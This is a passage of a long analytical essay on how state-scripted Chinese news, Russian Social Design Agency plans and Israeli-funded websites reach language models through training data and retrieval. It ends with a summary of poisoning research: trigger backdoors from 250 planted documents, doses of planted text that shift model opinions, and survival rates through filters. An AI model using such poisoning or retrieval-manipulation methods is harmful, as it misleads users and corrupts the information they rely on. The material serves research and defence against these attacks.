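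This copying launders the text without further effort by the state. An official writes a script, a newspaper prints it under its own name, another site, such as a manufacturer's, copies part of it, and a crawler saves the copy. The corpus then lists that site's address as the source. A developer who blocked every known government and news site would still have kept seven eighths of the matching pages.

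Counting by web address therefore misses most of this material. Li and colleagues counted that way and found that state media supplied only 0.2 percent of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2, another corpus derived from Common Crawl. The matches on known government and news sites also make up about 0.2 percent of Chinese CulturaX. The two teams used different corpora and lists of sites, so the agreement may be partly coincidence.

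The 12.2 percent is probably too low, because no list of Chinese news sites is complete. A match does not prove that somebody copied a particular article. Chinese officials use many standard phrases, and a county office reporting on a party congress may repeat dozens of them without having seen the scripted article its report resembles. Waight and colleagues think the spread of such language explains more of the matches than the direct republication of scripts does. Official wording enters the corpus in both cases, but often nobody is passing along a specific story. This is closer to the undirected movement of racist material that Klein first called information laundering than to a KGB operation.

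### What commercial models could recite

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the team used a memorization probe. It selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases especially typical of state-coordinated media and a similar number typical of other Chinese pages in CulturaX. It then gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared the model's continuation with the real ending.

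The comparison used edit distance, the number of characters added, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. A phrase counted as memorised if the distance was below 0.4. By that standard, five models from the two companies had memorised between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases, and their rates for the ordinary phrases were no higher.

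Those rates are substantial, since models can recite only a small part of what they have trained on. But the test is stronger evidence that the models learned official wording than that they trained on particular articles. Many of the phrases are slogans, such as a list of doctrines ending with "Xi Jinping's Thought on Socialism with Chinese Characteristics for a New Era", which a model could have learned from many different notices. In one case that counted as memorised, the model completed the name of that doctrine and then continued with different words. The team therefore tried random three-sentence passages from scripts that many newspapers had printed. The models reproduced some of these too, which is better evidence that they had trained on the articles themselves.

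### Training Llama on scripted news

To see whether such text changes a model's answers, the team continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a small Meta model that had seen very little Chinese. It trained separate versions on three sets of Chinese documents:

- scripted news articles;
- other news from state-controlled media, similar in topic, year and length;
- ordinary CulturaX pages of similar length that did not match any state-coordinated text.

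Every version then received the same question-answering training, mostly in English. The researchers asked each one, in Chinese, 144 questions about China. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare its answers with those of a Llama model without the extra pretraining and judge which reflected better on China.

After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Even a slightly more favourable answer counted, so the figure does not mean that 80 percent of the answers were propaganda. Some answers did change greatly, though. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democratic country whose system reflects "people's democracy". The version trained on other state news also answered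 no but described the system as a hybrid, and the version trained on ordinary pages still described it as autocratic.

On average, all three sets made the answers more favourable, scripted news the most and ordinary pages the least, but individual answers did not always follow that order. The version trained on ordinary pages answered that China's local elections were fair and wrongly described the system as multi-party, while the version trained on unscripted state news mentioned "many unfair regulations".

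The effect also appeared in other languages, especially Japanese and traditional Chinese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the articles. The team got similar results with the newer Llama 3.1 8B. The effect was weaker when the model was later trained to answer questions in Chinese.

The experiment is a poor guide to the size of the effect in a commercial model. Llama was trained on the scripted articles last, and recent text tends to influence a model more than earlier text. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' summary for general readers, urges caution for this reason. In commercial training data, state news is also scattered among trillions of other words, and much more extensive training follows. Other teams have planted text in models under different conditions, and their results help show how far this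 one generalises.

### The same question in two languages

If commercial models learn about China partly from state text in Chinese, their answers should favour the Chinese government more in Chinese than in English. The team tested this by asking GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. The team then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language. The assistants chose the Chinese answer as more favourable 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China but 52.8 percent of the time for other questions, so the Chinese answers were not simply more favourable in general.

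The researchers then used language models as judges to cover more systems. The Chinese-language answer about China was more favourable in 68.8 percent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 88.2 percent for Claude Opus, 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5 and 84 percent for GPT-4o. The percentage was higher for the larger of each company's two models. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese.

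The pattern held for 952 questions about Xi or the Communist Party that real people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. In a separate sample of 98 political conversations with ChatGPT, 46 users wanted it to write something, often a school essay or a document for work, and 29 wanted information or an opinion. A user who hands in such an essay under their own name adds another step between the original source and the reader.

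### Thirty-seven countries

The last study covered 37 countries that each have at least 70 percent of the speakers of their national language, so each country's media probably supply much of the text in that language. The team asked about each country's leaders and institutions in English and in the national language, then compared the gap between the answers with the country's press freedom score from Reporters Without Borders.

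Answers in a country's national language favoured those in power more when its press was less free. In the countries with the freest press, the language made little difference or the answers in the national language were slightly more critical. The pattern disappeared when the team asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages, so it does not come from a general tendency toward favourable answers in those languages.

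State media can make up a large part of a model's training data in a small language. Li and colleagues found that they supply 8.3 percent of the Turkmen pages in FineWeb-2 and 7.8 percent of the Belarusian ones. But the amount of state media cannot fully explain the favouritism the audit found. Editorially independent public media supply 7.7 percent of the pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, yet the audit found no comparable favouritism in the freest countries, which include Norway.

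This study shows only a correlation. Countries without a free press differ from Norway in many other ways, including how much their citizens publish online.

### Whether state direction is the cause

Chinese-language writing might favour the Chinese government even if no official directed it. Most people who write in Chinese live in China, and people often describe their own country more warmly than foreigners do. The Llama experiment partly supports this explanation, because ordinary Chinese pages also made the model more favourable to the government.

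Two results suggest that national feeling is not the whole explanation. Scripted articles changed Llama more than other state-controlled news on similar subjects did. The 37-country audit also found different gaps in Norway and Turkmenistan, though the gaps should be the same if people everywhere simply praise their own country. But nobody outside the company that makes a commercial model can tell how much of its gap comes from state scripts and how much from ordinary opinion, because that would require retraining the model without the scripts.

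Waight and colleagues name two main limits of their work. They can identify only some state-influenced text, and they have no commercial model trained without such text for comparison. The first limit also affects the ordinary pages in the Llama experiment. Their authors wrote under censorship, so treating the pages as ordinary opinion may understate the state's influence.

Developers' own choices could also produce differences between languages or countries. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a test in which the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from six companies to write political criticism. The models refused 34 percent of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 percent of those about freer countries, although the testers were in Australia. Gemini 3 Pro often cited laws against insulting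 the monarch when it refused requests about Thailand and Cambodia. A model can learn about such a law from a neutral source and apply it too widely, without having absorbed any propaganda.

DeepSeek's models are another exception. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model was more biased towards Beijing's position on Taiwan in English than in Chinese, the opposite of what one would expect from the mix of training text. The paper offers one speculative explanation, that the company deliberately trained the model to promote Beijing's views to foreigners.

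Retrieval may widen the language gap in everyday use. For NewsGuard's *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 AI tools on ten false pro-China claims. The tools repeated the claims 33 percent of the time in Mandarin and 24 percent of the time in English. Lin and Blachez attribute the difference to the sources and systems the tools rely on in each language.

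### The replication on newer models

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and the commercial models it tested were obsolete by the time it appeared. The team therefore repeated the main tests on 2026 models and posted the results on a website.

*Model Audit*, one of the site's pages, found that all nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, still gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. The smallest gap that the page discusses is DeepSeek V4 Pro's, at 59 percent, because its English answers were already strongly favourable to Beijing. *Cross-Model Audit*, which compared the models with one another, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages. The gap between languages is therefore a poor measure of a model's overall slant.

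The replication treats refusals differently from the original. In the paper, judges compared refusals with answers, and the refusal usually lost. The website drops any question that a model refused in either language, which removed 23.8 percent of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 22.5 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The remaining questions may be the less sensitive ones. The 37-country result with GPT-5.5 again showed the link with press freedom. Dropping refusals matters less there, because *Cross-National Audit* reports a refusal rate of only 2.5 percent for that model.

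*Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models have memorised more of the state phrases. Changes to the test may explain part of that increase. The newer models received an instruction to continue the text without comment, and could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. The scoring program looked for the expected ending anywhere in the output, so longer outputs had more chances to match.

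### Influence without a plan

Almost all the scripted articles predate ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. Their authors wanted to influence Chinese newspaper readers and were very unlikely to have had chatbots in mind. The researchers write in Good Authority that they have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence language models in the past.

State-coordinated text reaches models because of the same qualities that make it useful as propaganda. The state publishes a great deal of it, makes it free to read, and has many outlets repeat the same wording. Crawlers can easily collect free pages, and models learn repeated phrases better than rare ones. CIA officers knew that the stories they placed abroad might reach the United States, but a Chinese official who scripted an article in 2015 had no reason to expect that an American company's software would learn from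 it.

Other kinds of text also seem to affect models without anyone intending it. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared the political stances in three largely English training collections with those of the models trained on them. Across eight policy issues, the correlation was 0.88, and most models already showed it before the later stages of training. A correlation over eight issues cannot establish the cause, but it is consistent with a model's opinions partly following the mix of its training text, whether or not anyone chose that mix for political reasons.

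### What censorship removes

The 1.64 percent figure captures only part of the state's influence on the corpus, because text matching can find what a state has added to the web but not what censors have deleted or what people were afraid to write.

Deleting pages can shape training data as much as publishing them. Suppose the web has 1,000 pages about an official, of which 240 repeat state text and 300 criticise him. If censors delete 250 of the critical pages, the state's share rises from 24 to 32 percent without any new articles, and pages with state text outnumber critical ones almost five to one. A model trained on the remaining pages will learn that people rarely criticise this official.

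*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) examines how censorship affected two Chinese-language encyclopedias. China has blocked all of Chinese-language Wikipedia since May 2015, which reduced its traffic by about 3 million page views a day. An earlier block also led users outside mainland China to contribute less, because they had fewer readers. Baidu Baike, a Chinese competitor that reviews every edit before publication, grew to 16 times the size of Chinese-language Wikipedia. On sensitive subjects, its rules allow only government media as sources. When Yang and Roberts tried to create a page about Wu'erkaixi, a leader of the 1989 Tiananmen protests, the site returned an error.

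Yang and Roberts then compared word embeddings from the two encyclopedias. Embeddings represent words as lists of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways. The associations of words for democracy, freedom and protest differed significantly between the two. Yang and Roberts also trained programs to judge whether news headlines were positive or negative. The programs learned from the same headlines but used different embeddings, and they disagreed about headlines on elections, political figures and historical events. The encyclopedias have different writers as well as different rules, so censorship may not account for every difference. But a developer who chose Baidu Baike for its size would also have brought the effects of its rules into their program.

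Independent publishers can produce a similar imbalance by blocking crawlers. In English web crawls, Li and colleagues found that outlets under government editorial control supplied 39 percent of state-media pages in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025. The steepest rise began in late 2024, when pages from independent public broadcasters fell several-fold as publishers blocked crawlers. Some of the increase depends on classification, because the team counted American broadcasters such as Voice of America as controlled throughout, based on their 2025 status. With the 2022 classifications, the share still rose from 33 to 82 percent.

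## Leaked plans and disclosed contracts that name chatbots as targets

Chinese state text reached language models without anyone planning it, but two contractors for other governments planned to reach them, and their own documents are now public. Files from Russia's Social Design Agency leaked in 2026. Clock Tower X, an American firm working for Israel, had to disclose its contract by law. Researchers have no comparable documents for the Pravda network, so they infer its purpose from signs such as broken home pages.

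### The Social Design Agency's plans

The Social Design Agency (SDA) is a Moscow public relations firm that the United States, Britain and the EU have sanctioned for its work on Kremlin influence campaigns. Gnidaproject lists among the SDA's operations Doppelgänger, whose archived articles Llama failed to recite. The news outlet Delfi Estonia obtained leaked SDA files and shared them with other newsrooms. Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026) described the files for Delfi and OCCRP, a network of investigative reporters, in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West*. A month later, Bloomberg's Baker and Bengani (2026) reported in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* that there were 73 files, dated from May 2023 to April 2026.

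One file, "Projects 2026", lists eight projects. Two are "self-populating knowledge bases", copies of Wikipedia for Germany and Armenia in which editors would rewrite selected articles to suit Moscow. The table compares the plans that matter most for chatbots with what reporters found.

| Project | The agency's plan | What reporters found |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation Wikipedia for Germany | Over 200,000 pages in the database, 100 edited articles a month | No site |
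| Imitation Wikipedia for Armenia | Over 50,000 pages in the database, 100 edited articles a month | Three sites, which their host later suspended |
| Invented think tank | Sites in four languages, each rewriting 50 reports a month | One site in English |
| "Training" of AI platforms | Six platforms, "500 per month" | No trace |

The last target is unclear. Baker and Bengani paraphrase it as training six platforms a month. *Projects 2026*, a translation on the website of the exiled Kremlin critic Khodorkovsky, describes the agency as "training" six platforms on the edited articles, with the verb in quotation marks and a figure of 500 per month. osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections* gives 500 as the number of articles edited, but the file puts that number at 100. An outside firm cannot train ChatGPT. The planners may have meant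 pasting articles into chatbots 500 times, which would have little effect on the answers other users get, or they may have had no clear meaning in mind.

Bloomberg reports that the 200,000 German pages have been created, but according to the translation, they are in a database and the agency is still assembling the text. At 100 articles a month, its editors would alter only 1,200 in a year, or 0.6 percent of the total. The rest would presumably be ordinary encyclopedia text that serves as cover, like the stolen news on DC Weekly.

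This design suits retrieval better than training. A long article with a few altered paragraphs is a near-copy of the original, so deduplication would probably leave only one of the two in a training corpus, and the agency could not count on it being the altered one. Search engines are also designed to avoid showing near-identical pages, which may be why the plan includes 200 promotions a month through "behavioural factors". Russian marketers use that term for clicks and other visitor behaviour that search engines measure, which marketers often fake.

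### What reporters could confirm

Baker and Bengani found three sites with Russian-language pages about Armenia copied from Wikipedia. All three dated from January 2026 and shared one internet address. On one of them, the page about the Armenian diaspora no longer mentioned the dissolution of the Soviet Union. The agency had proposed hosting in Turkey to hide Russian involvement, and that site's host was a Delaware company with a Turkish office. News sites run by SNG-Media, a group that works with the SDA according to one of its brochures, credited pictures to the same obscure site, although the pictures were available on Wikipedia and elsewhere. Together these details are good evidence that the sites belonged to the project.

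The sites can hardly have affected Armenia's election on 7 June. The proposal, dated 14 April, promised 5,000 daily visitors within three months, so even if work had started immediately, the sites might not have reached that figure until five weeks after the vote. The host suspended them on 9 June, two days after Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan won decisively.

The reporters also checked 42 other sites, but this broader check provides less evidence about chatbots. The leak included screenshots of the software the operators used to manage their websites. Baker and Bengani looked the sites up in historical records of the Domain Name System, which links site names to internet addresses. All 42 had existed, and almost all had used the same address in Russia, which also appears in the leaked files. These records would be hard to fake afterward. They confirm that the operators ran a network, but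 not that the German encyclopedia was part of it.

The invented think tank, the "World Center for Strategic Studies", also exists, at least as a website. It publishes analyses without named authors, many of them rewritten from the work of real institutes. One summarised a paper presented at the French Institute of International Relations and added a conclusion that was not in the paper, that Europe faced a political and economic crisis. A reader or chatbot that used the summary could attribute this conclusion to the institute, when someone in Moscow had added it.

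Laine and colleagues date the English site's registration to 30 March 2026, and Baker and Bengani date the document with the German targets to 15 January. If that document is "Projects 2026", the agency reported that the site "has been launched" more than ten weeks before anyone registered the address that reporters found. The agency may have moved the site from an earlier address, or it may have told its sponsors about a launch that had not happened.

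No reporter has published an example of a chatbot citing the imitation encyclopedias or the think tank. Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports Wikipedia, told Bloomberg that copies of the encyclopedia rarely last because they lack the editors to stay current. Katerina Sedova, a former State Department official, worries more about small languages, because AI companies have few specialists in them who could spot a manipulative source. That danger is real, but the three Armenian sites were in Russian, which has plenty of competing text.

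### Why the files are probably genuine

Most of the files have no SDA logo and many have no clear author, so reporters cannot always tell whether a document came from the agency or from the Russian presidential administration. European officials and researchers told Bloomberg that the content and style matched those of SDA documents that came out in 2024. That is only moderate evidence of authenticity, since a forger could have studied the earlier documents. Thomas Rid, the historian of disinformation, also assumes the leak is genuine.

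The best evidence that the leaked files are genuine comes from material unrelated to AI. In September 2025 somebody left pigs' heads marked "Macron" outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris, and a Serbian court later convicted three men. The leaked report on the operation includes previously unpublished photographs of the heads before delivery, which a forger would have had to get from someone close to the attackers. The files also contain a gloomy horoscope for Pashinyan, and a similar one appeared in early May on a news site that the files attribute to the SDA.

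Genuine files can still contain false figures, and nobody outside the agency has verified the page counts in "Projects 2026".

### Israel's contract with Clock Tower X

The Foreign Agents Registration Act, a US law of 1938, requires people who do political work for foreign governments to register with the Justice Department, file their contracts and label the material they distribute. Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign, registered the firm Clock Tower X under the act in September 2025. Its client was the German branch of Havas, a French advertising group working for the Israeli government. Responsible Statecraft, the Quincy Institute's online magazine, reported that the contract was worth $6 million and covered social media, podcasts and search engines. The work also included "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations".

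The phrase is clumsy, but Parscale has made its meaning clear. According to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*, he confirmed that he was using the sites to influence search results and chatbots, and said that he was correcting false claims. The signed contract, the working websites and Parscale's own admission are stronger evidence of intent than the SDA's files, which leave it unclear which proposals the Kremlin approved.

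Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) describes how Market Brew, a company in which Parscale's firm invests, created nine websites and an imitation AI platform, then tested which pages the platform picked up. The platform favoured pages with solid sources, a factual tone and tight organisation. Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, said that nobody can persuade an AI system directly, but that a publisher can make its facts "eligible to be part of" an answer. He was describing retrieval, which press coverage often calls training.

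Few people seem to have read the sites. Poulson found in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager* that the home page video on one site, Allyvia, had 364 views. The footer of every site says that Clock Tower X distributes the material "on behalf of the State of Israel". A visitor who scrolls down can therefore learn who is paying, which was never true of a CIA magazine. But if a chatbot takes a passage from the page and cites "Allyvia" without the footer, the chatbot's user won't see who paid for it.

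### How much of the money was for chatbots

Many reports put the contract at $46.5 million, but the filings do not show that Israel spent that much on chatbots. In June 2026 Clock Tower X (2026) disclosed payments of $4.5 million a month from April to October, or $31.5 million in all. It listed them as "Digital Advertising", described the purpose as a campaign against antisemitism and did not mention chatbots. The $46.5 million figure seems to come from adding the original $6 million and a later $9 million to the $31.5 million. Poulson describes the $9 million as an increase from $6 million, which would make the total $40.5 million.

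Ynet's *$45 million for AI text messages* (2026), which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, lists AI-generated text messages, advertising in conservative media and approaches to influencers among the things the money paid for. Nobody has published what share of the money went to the websites.

### Whether chatbots used the sites

The *Washington Examiner* could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any of the 11 sites it had identified. In April 2026, Axios asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas using wording from one of the sites, and the answer cited none of them.

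In July, the investigative news outlet Drop Site asked the AI search engine Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. Perplexity answered "Yes" and listed Allyvia as its top source. Microsoft's Copilot also cited the sites. These results don't contradict the earlier failures, because the products, questions and months were different.

Drop Site's example shows that a paid page reached a user, but not that the page changed the answer. Perplexity might have answered yes anyway, and nobody has published the same test with Allyvia blocked. Another of Drop Site's questions asked for the latest news from Paxpoint, one of Parscale's sites, so a chatbot that cites Paxpoint in reply is only following the request.

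The citations in the test showed only that the chatbots had retrieved the sites, but coverage of the test claimed more. The version on the Quincy Institute's website, *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026), adds "It's Working" to its headline. A month later, Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) reported that Copilot and Gemini had been "successfully trained" on the sites.

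### The Hanover Institute

That second article was mainly about another contractor, Piro, a New York production company that runs the Hanover Institute for Public Policy for the Israeli government's advertising agency. The institute names no researchers and has no address. *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026) summarises a *Guardian* investigation that counted more than 560,000 words published on the institute's site between 6 and 14 August. The SDA's plan called for 58 texts a month from each of its think tank sites, so Hanover's 124 reports over those nine days were more than twice the Russian monthly quota for one site.

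Almost every headline is a question someone might type into a chatbot, such as "Is Israel Carrying Out a Genocide in Gaza?" The reports cite real bodies, including UN agencies and Amnesty International, and some contradict Israeli government claims. Their slant comes from what they emphasize. The Hanover Institute's *Is Israel Committing War Crimes in Gaza?* (2026) opens by stating that no court has entered a verdict, and the *Guardian* found the same kind of statement in 20 of the 124 reports. Such statements can be accurate and still draw attention away from the evidence behind the accusation, so fact-checkers who look for false claims would miss most of the slant.

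Piro's agreement does not mention AI, so the evidence of intent comes from elsewhere. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes a file that makes the site easier for language models to read. Piro also advertises "AI Story Optimization", which it says shapes how chatbots describe a client. Calcalist reports that in Politico's tests, ChatGPT and Perplexity cited Hanover's articles in answers about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism. The chatbots evidently retrieved articles from a new site within weeks, but the citations alone do not show whether the answers became more favourable to Israel.

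### Who gains from large numbers

Contractors have to persuade a sponsor to keep paying, and the sponsor usually cannot check what they achieved. In the leaked chats, the Kremlin official Sofia Zakharova discusses funding and waits for approval from above, so the people reporting to her had good reason to send impressive figures. One internal report credits the Storm-1516 story about a Dubai apartment with 86 million views, 10 million of them on posts by the operation's own contractors. Another lists 10.6 million views for a story about Pashinyan's supposed French villa, including 2 million from contractors. Like the Clemson team's counts of posts, these figures measure how much attention the stories got, not whether people believed them.

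The agency advertises itself in the same spirit. VSquare describes a video from the 2024 leak in which its head, Ilya Gambashidze, sits at a computer in a camouflage hoodie, with the promise of "300 media outlets, 20 think tanks" on the screen. The targets in "Projects 2026" are more restrained, but they count only output, such as texts, pictures and posts, so the agency could meet them all without changing any chatbot's answers. Stasi officers likewise claimed more credit for the AIDS story than they had earned.

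Parscale's contract sets a minimum of 50 million impressions a month and includes a measure of effect, "sentiment movement" among the people his content reaches. His team told Axios that popular AI systems were using the sites' information but declined to release any data. His filings are more reliable about the fees and contract terms, because he signs them under penalty of perjury, but nobody has to swear that the work succeeded.

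Critics of an operation, like its contractors, can have an incentive to overstate its success, since a campaign that works makes a better story than one that wastes money. Both may then claim that chatbots have absorbed the message, though neither has shown it.

A contractor knows what it is trying to do, so its plans are good evidence of intent even when its results are doubtful. But sales talk can distort stated intentions too. Because AI is fashionable, an agency might add "training" six platforms to a proposal to please a client. The line in the SDA's file is therefore weaker evidence than the Armenian sites, on which somebody had at least spent time and money.

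Israeli officials seem to have been dissatisfied. Ynet's *Israel hired Trump’s former digital guru to sway MAGA over Iran deal* (2026), which summarises an investigation by *Time*, quotes a complaint from Jerusalem about Parscale that "things have only gotten worse." Axios cites a Pew survey in which 60 percent of Americans viewed Israel unfavourably, up from 53 percent a year earlier. Neither the complaint nor the survey measures the websites' effect, because the wars in Gaza and Iran could have moved opinion far more than any chatbot did.

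## Experiments on how much planted text changes a model

Researchers can measure the effect of planted text by training two copies of a smaller model, one with the text and one without, and comparing their answers. Outsiders cannot run this test on a commercial model because they cannot remove a contractor's websites from its training data. The experiments on smaller models show that planted text can change a model's answers, and that the size of the change depends on what else the training data contains about the subject and on later training.

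### Triggers and beliefs

Researchers who plant text in training data have one of two goals. Some build a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Others try to change what the model says about a subject when anyone asks in ordinary words. They often call this changing the model's "beliefs", usually meaning the probabilities it gives to two competing statements.

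A backdoor could help a state sabotage a system, but it is of little use for persuasion. A government that wants voters to believe there is reactor waste under a pier needs chatbots to make that claim to people who don't know the trigger phrase.

### The 250-document result

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the most famous of these experiments, a project by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training data. The documents created a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

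One hundred planted documents were too few to change a model, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to plant a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to attack.

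It is easy to conclude from this that 250 articles could change a model's political answers, but the experiment does not show that. A trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, so the planted documents are almost the only evidence the model has about what should follow it. If P is the number of planted pages on a subject and O the number of other pages, the planted share is:

P / (P + O)

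Almost no other pages contain a trigger phrase, so the planted articles make up close to 100 percent of the pages that contain it, however large the corpus. If a million other pages cover a war, 250 planted articles make up 0.025 percent of the pages about it, but if only five other pages mention a pier, the same 250 make up 98 percent.

The team did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour.

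### Opinions planted in pretraining

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted opinions that needed no trigger. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them planted. The planted text consistently favoured one product over a rival or gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison. After two rounds of chatbot training, the models still favoured the planted answers more often than unpoisoned models did. One model's answer to a user stated that California is larger than Texas and gave made-up areas for both.

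The planted 0.1 percent comes to 100 million tokens for 100 comparisons, or at least a million tokens per comparison. A million tokens is equivalent to about 1,500 articles of 500 words.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reused three of the product comparisons, such as Citroën against Renault, and varied the amount of planted text. It measured how often a model gave the higher probability to a sentence favouring the planted brand. The table shows the percentage-point increase over an unpoisoned model for the study's smallest and largest models.

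| Planted share of training tokens | 65 million parameters, after pretraining | The same, after chatbot training | 1.3 billion parameters, after pretraining | The same, after chatbot training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The larger model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so the lowest dose was roughly 520,000 tokens. That is slightly more than the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents that made Souly and colleagues' models produce gibberish. The lowest dose raised the larger model's average preference for the three planted brands from 52.5 to 63.7 percent, and chatbot training removed most of the gain.

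The two experiments agree in one respect, though. The 65-million-parameter model at the 0.01 percent dose was trained on about 260,000 planted tokens and shifted by 9.5 points. A 709-million-parameter model at the 0.001 percent dose was trained on about 284,000 and shifted by 11.1 points. The planted share differed tenfold but the effect was similar, so a bigger corpus may not dilute planted opinions as much as one would hope. This may apply only to subjects that few web pages discuss, such as whether Citroën is better than Renault on rural roads.

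The teams' results differ on whether planted opinions survive chatbot training. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, the largest model kept only about 14 percent of the shift at the highest dose. The remaining 2.6 points could be noise, since there were 20 test comparisons per pair of brands. Zhang and colleagues found a lasting effect in larger models. The two teams used different chatbot training, which may explain the disagreement, but nobody has tested that.

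### Claims closer to propaganda

A rumour about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires provides a more realistic test. Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people for various fire offences, and had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, further trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from the false posts, and trained other copies on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text. They then asked each copy for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. In 15 of 36 answers, the model trained on the false posts asserted that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Most of the questions did not mention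 arson.

Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the number 183. Others reported 133, 18 or 13 arrests. In a follow-up, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately. Passages containing "arrests for arson" produced the false story in 7 of 12 answers even when they gave the correct number, 24. Passages with accurate wording never produced it, even when they gave the number as 183. This is a problem for anyone who relies on tracers, because a model can drop the distinctive detail and keep the story. A search for "forty-one drums" would miss answers that mention reactor waste without giving the amount.

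A model can also repeat a planted claim without using it in other tasks. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on 1,000 statements per country that gave a false capital, such as Berlin for France. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 96 to 100 percent of the time. The researchers then used the models' yes-or-no answers to pick a capital from eight cards. This method picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements. An audit that uses only direct questions could therefore overestimate how much a planted claim affects decisions.

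Plausible claims take hold better than absurd ones. For each of 24 false claims, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 artificial documents supporting the claim and an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model generally kept defending the plausible claims, such as that a golfer had turned down a move to a rival tour, even when a second model argued against them. A false law of gravity took hold less firmly. The model used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

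Varied documents also influenced the model's reasoning more than paraphrases of a single text did. Networks that mostly copy articles, like Pravda, may therefore be better at getting a model to recite an article than at getting it to apply the claims.

False medical text has similar effects. Alber and colleagues (2025), whose work Tian and Rizoiu discuss, had reviewers judge passages without knowing which model had written them, and concluded that poisoned training data makes medical models more harmful. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, researchers added false examples later in training. The more they added, the less often the model recommended Covid-19 vaccines, but its scores on standard medical tests barely changed.

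*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) reports the most directly political experiment. Researchers trained copies of the model Qwen3-8B on matched political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI generates with AI. They then had each copy debate simulated users and recorded how often it adopted the users' positions. The original model and the Wikipedia version adopted left-wing users' positions more often, while the Grokipedia version more often adopted those of right-wing users, especially radical ones. The Social Design Agency's imitation encyclopedias could in principle have a similar effect, but only if a developer trained a model on the altered articles in bulk.

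These experiments on rumours, facts and politics all have the same weakness as the one on Chinese scripted news. The researchers added the planted text at the end, by further training a finished model, so the results probably overstate the effect on a commercial model.

### Filters, duplicates and competing text

Much planted text never reaches a model. Graf and colleagues estimated how much would get through if someone posted it as comments on other people's websites. They did not post anything on live sites, and instead replaced existing comments in archived pages. Only 3.4 percent of pages had comments, the software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9 percent of the planted ones, and 5.5 percent of the pages with those comments then passed the filters. Overall, the chance of success for a page was:

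0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent

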